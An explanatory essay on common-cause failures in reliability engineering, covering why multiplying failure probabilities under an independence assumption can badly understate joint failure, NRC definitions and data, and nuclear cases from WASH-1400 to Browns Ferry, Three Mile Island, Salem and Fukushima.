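# Common-cause failures in reliability engineering and what they show about assuming independence

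## Redundancy, the product rule and the effect of dependence

Reliability engineering is the study of how often equipment fails and what designers can do about it. Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, trace it to the years just after the First World War, when engineers compared one-, two- and four-engine aircraft by counting accidents per hour of flight. A second engine is a simple case of redundancy, providing more components than a function needs so that the function survives if some of them fail. Redundancy protects less well against common-cause failures, in which several components fail through one shared cause, as when two engines stop because both draw on the same contaminated fuel. Calculations that treat the engines as unrelated leave such failures out. Some estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe also multiply probabilities, so the engineers' experience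 is relevant to them.

Suppose that a pump fails to work on 1% of the occasions when an operator needs it, a figure engineers call its unavailability, and that a second pump in parallel can do the whole job alone. Each parallel chain of equipment that can perform the same safety function is called a train. If the two trains fail independently, both will be out on 1% of 1% of occasions, or one in 10,000, and a third train lowers the figure to one in a million. Each extra pump costs about as much as the last and divides the estimated failure probability by another hundred, which would be hard to achieve with a better pump. These estimates are valid only if the trains do fail independently.

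### Fault trees and cut sets

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the probability of accidents in systems with thousands of components, such as nuclear plants and spacecraft, by modelling which combinations of failures lead to an accident. In NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) describe such a model as a collection of accident sequences. Each sequence begins with an initiating event, such as a fire, and follows the success or failure of one system after another until it reaches an end state. A PRA of the Space Shuttle can have tens of thousands of sequences, which draw on hundreds of fault trees.

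A fault tree is a diagram that breaks one system failure, the "top event", down into component failures. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed the technique in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst works backwards from the top event through its immediate causes and their causes, stopping at "basic events" that need no further breakdown. Fault trees mainly use two kinds of junction, OR gates and AND gates. At an OR gate, the output event happens if at least one input event does. For example, a valve may be shut because it broke or because a technician forgot to reopen it after a test. Redundancy appears as an AND gate, where the output event happens only if every input event does. For example, a power line may go dead only if both fuel cells and the backup battery fail.

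One small example in the handbook is a system that sprays water over a launch pad. Either of two parallel pumps can supply the nozzles, but all the water passes through a single valve. The top event, no water at the nozzles, happens if the valve fails closed OR both pump 1 AND pump 2 fail. A cut set is a set of failures that together are enough to fail the system, and it is minimal if every failure in it is needed. The minimal cut sets here are the valve failure alone and the failure of both pumps.

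Cut sets are informative even before anyone quantifies them. If a cut set has only one member, the design has no redundancy at that point. Stamatelatos and colleagues also warn about cut sets whose members are all alike, such as several identical valves, because a single manufacturing defect or a shared sensitivity to the environment could disable them all at once.

Analysts usually estimate the probability of the top event by adding the probabilities of its minimal cut sets. The sum is slightly pessimistic because two cut sets can occur on the same occasion, but the handbook puts the error at about ten percent or less when the individual probabilities are below 0.1. The earlier step of finding each cut set's probability matters more, and the simplest procedure is to multiply the unavailabilities of its members. Analysts do this largely because whole safety systems fail too seldom to leave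 a useful record, while individual pumps and valves fail often enough, in enough places, to provide one.

### Lusser's law and the chain rule

A product rule for reliability came out of wartime missile work, and it concerned systems with no redundancy at all. According to Høyland and Rausand, the first ten German V-1 missiles all exploded on the launching pad or came down too soon, in the English Channel, even though their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, who analysed the missile, derived a law for systems that work only if every component works. The reliability of such a system, R, is the product of the reliabilities of its parts:

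R = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Two components in series with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.8 make a system with a reliability of 0.76, which is worse than either. A hundred components in series at 0.99 each make a system with a reliability of only 0.37. Høyland and Rausand note that the product rule holds "under special assumptions". The important assumption is that the components fail independently.

There is an exact rule that needs no such assumption. For any two events A and B,

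P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is a conditional probability, the probability of B when A has happened. P(B), which assumes nothing about A, is the marginal probability of B. The rule follows from counting, since A happens on some fraction of all occasions and B also happens on some fraction of those. With more events the pattern continues, with P(C given A and B) as the third factor and so on, so it is called the chain rule. Independence is the special case in which P(B given A) equals P(B), so that A's happening makes no difference to the probability of B. An analyst can replace the conditional probability with the marginal one and write P(A) × P(B) only in this case.

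Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate the difference with playing cards. If you draw two cards from a full pack without replacing the first, the chance of at least one ace is 0.149, and the chance of at least one king is the same. Multiplying these gives 0.022 for drawing both an ace and a king, but the true figure is 0.012, because drawing an ace leaves only one card that could be a king. This dependence is negative, whereas in machinery the worry is usually positive dependence, where one event makes the other more likely. The handbook's example is a resistor that overheats and changes the probability that the transistor beside it will fail.

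In the handbook's account, PRA follows the chain rule, so each probability in an accident sequence is conditional on everything earlier in the sequence. At an AND gate, if the first failure changes the system (by bringing a standby unit into service, say), the second input should be "B given the occurrence of A". Multiplying marginal probabilities is therefore a shortcut that the method does not require. It is tempting because people tend to have only the marginal probabilities. To measure directly how often pump 2 fails when pump 1 has failed, an analyst can use only the occasions on which pump 1 had failed. If pump 1 is unavailable 1% of the time, that is one observation in every hundred.

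### What a small correlation does

The size of the error depends on how strongly the failures go together. One way to measure this is to score each component 1 on the occasions when it fails and 0 when it works, and then take the ordinary correlation coefficient, r, between the two columns of scores. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, give the general formula. When both components have the same failure probability p, it reduces to

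r = [P(both fail) − p²] / [p(1 − p)]

and, after rearrangement,

P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the joint failure probability under independence, and the second is what dependence adds. If p = 0.01 and r = 0.05, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000495, so the total is about 0.0006, six times the independent figure. A correlation of 0.05 would be considered negligible in much statistical work, but here it raises the probability that the second pump fails, given that the first has failed, from 1% to about 6%. A correlation of only about 0.01 would double the joint failure probability.

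The same correlation matters far more for good components than for poor ones:

| Failure probability of each component | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if r = 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2625 | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0145 | 1.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000595 | about 6 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000051 | about 51 |

If pump failures are independent, replacing two pumps that each have a 1% chance of failing with two that each have a 0.1% chance makes it 100 times less likely that both will fail. If the correlation between failures stays at 0.05, a double failure becomes only about 12 times less likely.

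The formula is valid only for some values of r, and the range depends on the probabilities of the two events. For events with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, Ferson and colleagues show that r must lie between −0.339 and 0.831, and that entering −1 produces a negative probability. For two components that each have a 1% probability of failure, the lowest possible r is about −0.01. Negative dependence can therefore lower the probability of joint failure by at most 0.0001, which is its full value under independence, whereas positive dependence can raise it by up to 0.0099. The result also depends on how correlation is defined. With r = 0.2 and event probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, the formula above gives a joint probability of 0.101, while the Frank model, also described by Ferson and colleagues, gives 0.0695. Under independence it would be 0.0638. With three or more components, the correlations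 between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail together.

### Limits on a joint probability

Often nobody knows the correlation. The marginal probabilities still set limits. Two events cannot happen together more often than the rarer of them happens at all, and if their probabilities add up to more than 1, they must overlap by at least the excess. For n events with probabilities a₁ to aₙ,

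max(0, a₁ + … + aₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all happen) ≤ min(a₁, …, aₙ)

If two events have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the probability of both lies between 0 and 0.001. The mathematician Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that no tighter limits exist without information about dependence. Multiplying the two probabilities, which assumes independence, gives 0.000002, or 1/500 of the upper limit.

The most that an analyst can understate a joint probability by assuming independence follows directly. Let n events each have probability p. Under independence the probability of all n is pⁿ. The ceiling is p, which they reach if they always happen together. The ratio of the two is

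p / pⁿ = 1/p^(n−1)

If three trains each fail with probability 0.01, the product rule gives a joint failure probability of one in a million, but the true value could be as high as one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times larger. The possible error is smaller for larger probabilities, at most a factor of 4 for three events at 0.5 each and about 2.4 for five events at 0.8. It also grows with the number of events, reaching a factor of 512 for ten events at 0.5. The product can also be too high. Five events at 0.8 have a product of 0.33, but their joint probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.8.

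Most redundant equipment presumably sits somewhere below the ceiling, but Ferson and colleagues think the ceiling can be a better guess than independence in some cases. Components from a single vendor, with the same inspection and repair history, or in the path of the same fire may be closer to perfect dependence than to independence. They also discuss a middle position, in which an analyst does not know how strong the dependence is but is confident that it is not negative. The joint probability of two events then lies between the product and the smaller of the two marginals. For probabilities of 0.003 and 0.005, that is between 0.000015 and 0.003. The lower bound is the result under independence, so assuming independence gives the most optimistic figure that the evidence allows for a redundant system.

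### Opposite effects on AND and OR

So far the events have been failures that must all happen before the system fails. Many systems fail if any one of several things goes wrong, and there dependence works in the other direction. For two events,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the marginal probabilities of two events are fixed, any increase in the probability that both happen lowers the probability that at least one happens by the same amount. With more than two events, dependence also lowers the probability of at least one if it makes it more likely that none of them happens, because the probability of at least one is 1 minus the probability of none.

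If ten events each have a probability of 5% and are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and the chance that all ten happen is about one in ten trillion. If they always occur together, both chances are 5%. The average number of events per occasion is 0.5 in either case, but dependence concentrates them in fewer occasions, with more events in each.

Lusser's law therefore underestimates reliability when failures are positively dependent. The machine with a hundred parts, each with a reliability of 0.99, has a reliability of 0.37 if the parts fail independently and 0.99 if they only fail together. The same clustering lowers the reliability of a redundant system.

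Most fault trees contain both kinds of gate, as the one for the launch-pad water system does. Suppose, for illustration, that each pump has an unavailability of 0.01 and the valve has one of 0.0001. Under independence, the pair of pumps contributes 0.0001 and the valve another 0.0001, for a total of about 0.0002, so an engineer would have equal reason to worry about each. With a correlation of 0.05 between the pumps, their contribution rises to about 0.0006 and the total to about 0.0007, so the pumps account for about six-sevenths of it. Positive dependence between the valve and the pumps would lower the total, because the two cut sets would occur together more often, but by no more than 0.0001.

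## What counts as a common-cause failure

The correlation of 0.05 between the two pumps was an assumption. To get a figure for real pumps, analysts have to read failure reports and decide which failures shared a cause, so they need a definition that settles doubtful cases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, keeps a database of common-cause failures that goes back to 1980. The NRC's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007), a manual for the people who fill it, has four criteria:

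1. Two or more components fail, are degraded, or have a defect that would have made them fail on demand.
2. They do so close enough together in time that the system might not complete its mission, the task and period that the PRA assumes.
3. The failures result from a single shared cause and coupling mechanism.
4. The failures arise inside the component boundary, the line that analysts draw around everything they treat as part of the component. For a motor-operated valve, this takes in the valve, its actuator and the circuit breaker that supplies it.

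Other industries use different definitions. In his lecture slides *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand quotes a process-industry standard under which the failures must also bring down the whole system. Under that standard, the loss of two out of three pumps to one cause would not count if the third could do the job alone, although it would count in the NRC's database.

### Root causes and coupling factors

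The third criterion has two parts. In Rausand's wording, the root cause explains why a component failed, and the coupling factor explains why several did. The NRC's example is a pair of pressure relief valves that failed to open because someone had set their opening pressures too high. The root cause is the human error, and the coupling factor is whatever led to the same error on both valves, such as a single calibration procedure used for both.

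The NRC sorts coupling factors into five classes: hardware quality, design, maintenance, operation and environment. For example, two diesel generators failed because the manufacturing process had left the same small pins brittle in both. At another plant, four pumps drew on the same seawater, and abrasive particles in it wore out three of them.

Removing a root cause makes each component more reliable, but it does not necessarily lower the fraction of failures that are shared. If a pump fails 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures have a cause that also disables its twin, better maintenance that halves every kind of failure reduces the pump's failure rate to 0.5%, but a tenth of its failures are still shared. Shared double failures become half as frequent, whereas two independent pumps would fail together only a quarter as often as before. Work on the coupling factor can reduce the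 shared fraction even if each component fails as often as before. For example, if a second technician sets the second valve from a separately prepared procedure, each valve is still as likely to be set wrongly, but fewer errors affect both.

### Other kinds of dependence

Components can also depend on each other because of how the system is meant to work. A pump that needs electricity stops working when the power is off and works again when it returns. Two pumps on the same power supply have a shared-equipment dependence. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. For example, if the valve on a pump's intake fails to open, the pump starts without water and is damaged, and opening the valve afterwards no longer helps.

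All of these raise the chance of joint failure, but the NRC does not class them as common-cause failures because the problem starts outside the boundary of the affected components. In 1985, at the San Onofre 1 reactor in California, a faulty breaker overloaded a control centre and cut power to two of six safety injection valves. Analysts labelled the event "explicitly modeled" in the database because a PRA already includes it in its model of the power supply.

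According to the NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), the 1975 Reactor Safety Study used "common-mode failure" for every kind of dependence. A 1983 procedures guide separated these into three categories: initiating events that strike many components, such as fires; dependences between systems, such as a shared power supply; and dependences between components, such as a common manufacturer or maintenance crew. The guide reserved the term "common-cause failure" for the last category. Some engineers still use the older term, which the NRC considers imprecise because it describes the symptom rather than the cause. Two valves can both fail to open for unrelated reasons, and one flood can stop a pump from starting and a valve from closing.

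### What the fault tree leaves out

Analysts can put a known dependence in the fault tree. Rausand gives the example of two pressure sensors that should both detect high pressure. They may fail separately, but solids may also plug their shared pipe connection, or someone may miscalibrate both. Each of these shared causes becomes a basic event that forms a cut set by itself, so the tree shows that the second sensor doesn't protect against it.

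This works only for causes that analysts have thought of and consider worth modelling. The NRC acknowledges that many mechanisms are unpredictable or poorly understood, and that others would cost too much to model individually. Analysts combine these into a single basic event, "the components fail from a common cause", and estimate its probability from past experience. The NRC gives poor maintenance management as one example of a factor that no fault tree contains. Apart from the analysis of human error, the common-cause event is the main way a PRA reflects how well an organisation runs its plant.

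The category therefore depends partly on what the rest of the model leaves out. An analyst who adds plugged connections to the fault tree should remove them from the common-cause data, or the model will count them twice.

The category also depends on what data are available. The NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* explains that a common-cause group usually contains only redundant components from one system in one reactor unit, because the agency collects its data that way. Similar valves in different systems may have the same maker and the same maintenance crew, but the NRC's standard plant models omit common-cause failures between systems. NRC staff call this omission nonconservative, meaning that it can understate risk.

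Even within one system, analysts may leave out a cause they know about. In 1998, the packing that seals the pump shaft failed on both the motor-driven and the turbine-driven feedwater pumps at one plant. Some NRC models include a common-cause event for such pumps, but the staff recommend against modelling it explicitly because, with so few data, the added uncertainty would probably outweigh the benefit. They ask analysts to treat the possible underestimate from leaving it out as an uncertainty instead.

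### Hard cases

Suppose a technician finds a cracked part in one pump, inspects its twin and finds the same crack. Neither pump has failed in service, but the case meets the first criterion if the crack would have stopped them. Idaho National Laboratory's *General Insights from Analysis of Common-Cause Failure Data*, which covers US plants from 1980 to 2007, reports that the vast majority of events concern the condition of equipment, most commonly a defect found this way. Counting these events makes sense because the pumps would have failed together if an emergency had come before the inspection, but it means that a count of common-cause events consists mostly of defects found before they caused a failure.

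Some of these defects are slight. The NRC has analysts score each component from 0 (undamaged) to 1 (completely failed). In 2000, corrosion caused twelve of the fourteen relief valves at the Limerick 1 reactor to open at pressures 3.6% to 9.7% too high, and each of the twelve scored 0.1. Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, question whether settings that are merely out of tolerance belong in the data. Such "setpoint" events make up 53 of the 164 common-cause events recorded from 2006 to 2020, so if they don't count as failures, about a third of the recent events aren't common-cause failures.

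Failures days or weeks apart can also count, depending on how soon anyone would notice the first. If a running pump fails, an alarm usually sounds at once, so the NRC compares the gap between failures with the mission time, usually 24 hours. A standby pump may be broken for weeks before a test reveals it, so for standby equipment the NRC counts how many times the second component worked, in a test or in actual use, between the two failures.

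| Weight given to the timing | Running equipment: gap between failures | Standby equipment: successes of the second component in between |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Up to one mission time | None |
| 0.5 | One to two mission times | One |
| 0.1 | Two to three mission times | Two |
| Not a common-cause failure | Longer | More than two |

Failures of two emergency diesel generators that are tested monthly can thus be weeks apart and still get full weight. One of the NRC's examples fits the rule badly. A cooling-water pump overheated, apparently because it was misaligned with its motor, and eleven days later a second pump did the same. The NRC presents this as coupling through maintenance staff. But an alarm announced each failure, so with a mission time of 24 hours, the gap is too long under the rule.

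The definition has a time limit because redundancy fails only if the components are out of action at the same time. Rausand describes a room where humidity makes every gas detector more likely to fail, though perhaps at widely separated times. If technicians repair each detector before the next one fails, the system never has more than one out of action at a time.

In PRA, analysts treat earthquakes, fires and floods mostly as initiating events and model the physical processes separately, even though one earthquake may wreck every pump in a building. They usually keep less dramatic conditions, such as humidity, in the common-cause category. Wishart and colleagues want to exclude extreme environmental stress from that category too, such as debris drawn into a plant's cooling-water intake. They estimate that in groups of two components, about 22% of failures from extreme stress disable both,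 compared with about 2% of failures from all causes. They object that current models treat these events as random failures that could follow any initiating event, when the debris that disables the pumps may also have caused the reactor to shut down.

The last case involves no broken equipment. Idaho National Laboratory cites an event in which staff deliberately drained the day tanks of all the emergency diesel generators at the same time for chemical sampling. These small tanks feed fuel to the engines, so the generators could not have run. The event meets the fourth criterion if the tank counts as part of the generator, and the NRC lists a fuel tank among the generator's parts. For a diesel that fails because its storage tanks are empty, Wishart and colleagues argue that analysts should either extend the diesel's boundary to include the tanks or record the failure against the tanks.

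### Causes in US plants, 1980–2007

The database also separates partial from complete events. In a complete event, every component in the group fails outright, close together in time and from the same cause. Rasmuson, Mosleh and Wierman (2008), in *Some Component Insights from Analyzing NRC's Common-Cause Failure Database*, count over 1,700 common-cause events from 1980 to 2005, of which over 240, or about one in seven, were complete. Idaho National Laboratory gives the breakdown up to 2007:

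| | All events | Complete events |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | | |
| Internal to the component | 45.4% | 24.0% |
| Design | 23.2% | 22.4% |
| Human error | 16.9% | 36.0% |
| External environment | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| Other or unknown | 9.7% | 13.6% |
| **Coupling factor** | | |
| Maintenance | 48.9% | 29.2% |
| Design | 27.7% | 38.4% |
| Environment | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| Hardware quality | 7.7% | 7.2% |
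| Operation | 3.7% | 12.4% |

Human error accounts for about 17% of all events but 36% of complete ones. Combined with the counts up to 2005, these shares imply that roughly 30% of the events due to human error were complete, against 7% or 8% of those due to faults inside the components. Worn parts presumably fail at different times, whereas someone who drains every tank disables all the generators at once. Maintenance, by contrast, generally does not cause complete failures, according to the laboratory. Many of the complete events with design causes followed a modification to the plant.

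The cause figures are less precise than they look. Analysts can enter only one cause per event, usually the proximate cause, which is the condition that most obviously led to the failure. In an NRC example, a pump fails because a steam leak makes the room humid and moisture reaches the controls through a cabinet that maintenance staff had not sealed properly. The record might list only "humidity". Wishart and colleagues suspect that many failures attributed to wear happened because parts were not inspected and replaced in time. If so, some events in the first row of the table belong under design or human error. They also found events for which the common-cause record and the individual failure records gave different causes.

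### Defences

An engineer can try to prevent the initial failure, to stop it from reaching other components, or both. Rasmuson and colleagues point out that because plants do not investigate every failure fully, the coupling is often easier to identify than the root cause, and therefore easier to interrupt.

Physical separation protects against causes that spread through a place. In one of the NRC's cases, a leaking pipe sprayed water over the motors of a plant's feedwater pumps. A wall between the motors might have kept the water to one of them. Watertight doors limit floods in the same way.

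Diversity means using different equipment, suppliers, procedures or staff, so that one flaw is less likely to be present in every train. Differences in layout can help too. At one plant, air collected in a shared supply pipe and starved two motor-driven pumps that drew from its top, while a turbine-driven pump that drew from the side kept its supply. The packing failures of 1998 suggest that diversity has limits, and the NRC considers it impractical to write different maintenance procedures for identical machines.

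Staggering the work on different trains would have kept fuel in some of the diesel tanks. It also gives workers time to notice a mistake on one train before they repeat it on the next. Staggered tests can reveal hidden faults sooner, too. If two trains are each tested monthly, two weeks apart, a detectable fault that affects both will go unnoticed for at most about two weeks. When US plants find one component inoperable, they must generally test the remaining similar ones.

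Rasmuson and colleagues studied diesels, valves, pumps and circuit breakers, and found that surveillance was the most common way of preventing common-cause failures in them. Clearer labels help where trains look alike and staff might work on the wrong one. The database also has a code for events that analysts could find no practical defence against.

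## Nuclear power: what independence left out

The vocabulary of common causes and coupling factors grew out of a dispute over whether anyone could calculate the probability of a reactor accident. General Electric made an early attempt in 1953 at Hanford, a plutonium works it ran for the US government. Its head of statistics proposed to break a disaster down into a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, examine each one and combine the results. According to *WASH-1400*, a history of reactor risk assessment (Bartel 2016), the company concluded within eight months that it could not get realistic figures, partly because its staff had difficulty imagining all the paths to failure. Regulators instead drew up a list of credible accidents, such as the loss of outside power, and required designers to provide for them.

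According to the NRC's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), some earlier work put the failure probability of a safety system at one in 100 million or one in a billion. In 1969 E. P. Epler, an engineer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, objected to such calculations. He had "serious doubts as to the usefulness" of a calculation that considers only random events when common-mode failures might dominate. *Modeling of Multiple Sequential Failures During Testing, Maintenance and Calibration* (Samanta and Mitra, 1981) describes his article as the first on dependent failures. It prints his figure for that dominance as "10-5", which presumably means a factor of 100,000.

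A gap that wide is mathematically possible. If three channels each fail once in 300 demands, a joint failure is 90,000 times as likely under complete dependence as under independence. But Epler's warning applied to calculations that ignored dependence, and the best-known estimate of reactor risk, published six years later, considered it.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, began the first full probabilistic risk assessment of commercial reactors, directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400. The team analysed two plants in detail, one with a pressurised-water reactor and one with a boiling-water reactor, and extended the results to the 100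 reactors it expected to be running by about 1980. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

The analysts looked for dependence in several places. If an accident would expose two pumps to the same heat and pressure, they raised the pumps' failure rates and coupled the failures. They gave each component the same label throughout the fault trees, so the failure of a storage tank feeding two safety systems counted as a single event that could disable both. They also treated some repeated human errors as linked.

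For dependence that they could not model in this way, they used bounds. For two components that each fail with probability p, these were p² (independence) and p (complete dependence), and the analysts usually took the geometric mean of the two:

√(p² × p) = p^1.5

For two components that each fail with probability p = 0.01, the bounds are 0.0001 and 0.01. The estimate is their geometric mean, 0.001, which is ten times what the product rule gives. For three such components, the bounds are p³ and p, so the estimate is p², or 0.0001, while the product rule gives 0.000001. The geometric mean came from assuming that the uncertainty was log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the true value followed a bell curve centred midway between the logarithms of the bounds.

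The formula contains a hidden assumption about how strongly failures go together. Since p^1.5 is p multiplied by √p, the chance that the second component fails when the first has failed is √p, and it shrinks as the components improve:

| Failure probability of each component | Both fail, product rule | Both fail, geometric mean | Second fails, given that the first has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 32% |
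| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000032 | 3.2% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.000001 | 1% |

There is no obvious reason why better components should share a smaller fraction of their failures. The beta-factor model, developed at about the same time, keeps that fraction fixed. Samanta and Mitra conclude that the geometric mean increasingly underestimates joint failures as p falls, because the estimate is reduced by a very low lower bound that nobody has much confidence in.

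Even so, dependence dominated many of the study's results. In the pressurised-water plant, the NRC attributed 80% of the unavailability of the sprays that cool the containment building to common modes, a category that included linked human errors. For the controls that start emergency cooling, common modes accounted for 1% of the failure probability of a single train but 68% of the probability that both would fail. For another pair of control trains, the share was 92%.

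These shares give a rough idea of how much assuming independence would have distorted the estimates. Removing a common-mode share of 68% makes a system look about 3 times as reliable, and removing 92% makes it look about 12 times as reliable. These errors are serious, but far smaller than a factor of 100,000. One reason is that single failures, tests and repairs limit how low the unavailability of many systems can go. Equipment that technicians take out of service for one hour a week is unavailable 0.6% of the time, however good its parts are. The shares depend on the analysts' judgement, but the totals could be checked against service records for the only two systems that had failed often enough. In both, the predicted and observed failure rates agreed to within about a factor of two.

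### The Lewis review and the industry's reply

Critics attacked the study's executive summary, which compared reactors favourably with air travel, dam failures and hurricanes. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group of seven under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group included past critics and past defenders of the study. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) endorsed fault trees and event trees as a method but found much wrong with how the study had used them.

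Lewis and colleagues were harshest about the study's use of the geometric mean of a lower and an upper bound. Their example was the failure of three adjacent control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they enter the core. The study put the probability that one rod fails when needed at one in 10,000. The lower bound assumed that the rods fail independently, which makes the probability that all three fail one in a trillion. The upper bound assumed that when one rod fails, all three fail 1% of the time, which gives one in a million. The geometric mean is one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues called the lower bound absurdly low and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". The ordinary average of the two bounds is about one in two million, or 500 times higher than the geometric mean.

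They preferred an estimate that NRC staff had based on experience. In 659 reactor-years, one rapid-shutdown system had been found inoperable, during a test at a German plant of US design. If monthly tests reveal such a fault after two weeks on average, the system is unavailable about 0.006% of the time. That is four to five times the study's figure, and it is the most direct evidence in the review that the study understated how likely a redundant system was to fail. But the estimate rests on a single event. By the usual statistical methods, one event is compatible with a true rate anywhere from a fortieth of the observed one to more than five times it, so the study's figure could still have been right.

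The group's verdict was more cautious than many later accounts suggest. It judged the treatment of common-cause failure inadequate and said that it "may be nonconservative", meaning that it may have made reactors look safer than they were. The group also found errors in the other direction, because the study gave operators little credit for improvising during an accident and many of its inputs reflected regulators' habit of making pessimistic assumptions. The group could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low. Its members were certain that the error bands were too narrow, but they could not say by how much. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with much confidence that core melts were far rarer than experience alone had established.

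An accident that requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in a hundred, happens on average once in a million trials. The chance of an accident reaches 1% only after about 10,000 trials, and by then the first failure alone has happened about a hundred times. Engineers can learn from these warnings, but a shared cause that produces all three failures together may not give them any.

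Lewis and colleagues also worried that the study's list of accident sequences might be incomplete. Its analysts had cut the possible sequences for the pressurised-water plant from about 130,000 to 78 by discarding those that were physically meaningless or too improbable to matter, and a common cause might make a discarded sequence likely enough to matter. The NRC had a partial answer. Before dropping a sequence as improbable, the analysts had treated its double and triple failures as single ones, the upper limit for any dependence, and had checked that the sequence was still about a hundred times less likely than the dominant ones. In 51 of the 78 remaining sequences, at most one system had to fail after the initiating event, so dependence between systems could not make them more likely.

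This protects well against an unexpected link between failures already in the trees, but not against a hazard missing from the trees. Lewis and colleagues were not persuaded that the analysis was complete. They thought protection against common-cause failures should come mainly from dealing with the events that start them, and they listed fires, earthquakes, sabotage, explosions, electrical failures, human error, floods and tsunamis, and storms. Most of these fall outside the NRC's later definition of a common-cause failure.

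The electricity industry agreed with much of the review but thought the study was too pessimistic. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) compared the Lewis review with its own in *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*. It calculated that the study's average result was most likely too high by a factor of 12 and could be too low by at most a factor of 4. EPRI also found the error bands too narrow by a factor of 13, so critics and industry agreed that the study was overconfident.

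According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, the commissioners accepted the Lewis findings, disavowed the executive summary and told their staff to use the method with caution. The core melted at Three Mile Island two months later.

### Four failures of redundancy

A hazard that strikes a whole plant enters a risk estimate as a product of two terms:

P(hazard) × P(all trains fail given the hazard)

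An analyst can underestimate how often a hazard occurs, either by omitting it or by thinking it too rare. An analyst can also underestimate the chance that the hazard disables every train, by assuming that some will survive. Only the second mistake is about dependence. Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in ten years and that its two emergency generators then both fail with probability 0.001, so that it loses all power once in 10,000 years. If a flood that cuts outside power and disables both generators also comes once in 1,000 years, total power loss becomes eleven times as frequent. An analyst who had left out the flood could double the 0.001 to allow for more dependence between the generators and still miss most of the risk.

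On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama accidentally started a fire in the electrical cables. The fire disabled various redundant safety systems because their cables ran too close together, in violation of the separation rules. Seven of the eleven valves that relieve pressure in the reactor failed early. The other four failed after five and a half hours, when their shared air supply ran out. By then, the only source of cooling water was a small pump meant for another purpose. Staff repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

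Shared cable routes and a shared air supply explain nearly all the lost equipment, so the second term was much higher than the designers intended. The first term was also wrong. The 1974 draft of the Reactor Safety Study contained no numerical estimate for large electrical fires. The final version added one, put the chance that the Browns Ferry fire would have melted the core at about 1 in 300, and found no significant effect on total risk. Part of that calculation treated the failure time of the last four valves as random. Lewis and colleagues objected that the valves had run out of air, and compared the method to predicting that a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next tank.

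**Three Mile Island, 1979.** On 28 March the Pennsylvania plant's main pumps stopped supplying water to the steam generators. Three auxiliary pumps started as designed, but closed valves on both supply lines blocked their water. Somebody had probably left the valves closed after a test two days earlier. WASH-1400's analysts had foreseen this kind of error. Samanta and Mitra describe a case from the study in which an operator leaves the discharge valves of all the auxiliary feedwater pumps closed after monthly tests. The analysts treated the errors as dependent because the operator tests the pumps one after another under the same procedure.

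The closed valves are a good example of a common-cause failure, but they do little to explain the accident. Operators opened them after eight minutes, and the presidential commission that investigated found that the delay added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. The core melted because a relief valve had stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments into thinking the reactor had too much water, cut back the emergency supply. Their mistake did defeat redundancy, since it made no difference how many emergency pumps worked. Wellock notes that the study had identified both small leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, which helped restore the study's reputation.

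On 25 February 1983, the protection system at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey sent a signal for an automatic shutdown. Opening either of two circuit breakers would have cut the power that held the control rods out of the core, but both stayed closed. Their tripping devices were of the same type, and poor maintenance had left both liable to stick. An operator shut the reactor down by hand within half a minute, and there was no damage. The breakers had failed in the same way three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because an operator had ordered a manual shutdown at almost the same moment as the automatic signal.

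This event comes closest of the four to what Epler had in mind. The shared design and maintenance account for the whole failure, with no outside hazard involved. The manual signal worked because it also operated a different tripping device on the same breakers.

**Fukushima Daiichi, 2011.** An earthquake on 11 March cut off outside power to this Japanese plant, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, whose defences were designed for one of about 6 metres. It flooded most of the diesels, along with switchboards, batteries and the pumps that drew cooling water from the sea. A few air-cooled diesels stayed dry, but most of these were useless because the switchboards they fed had flooded. Three reactor cores melted.

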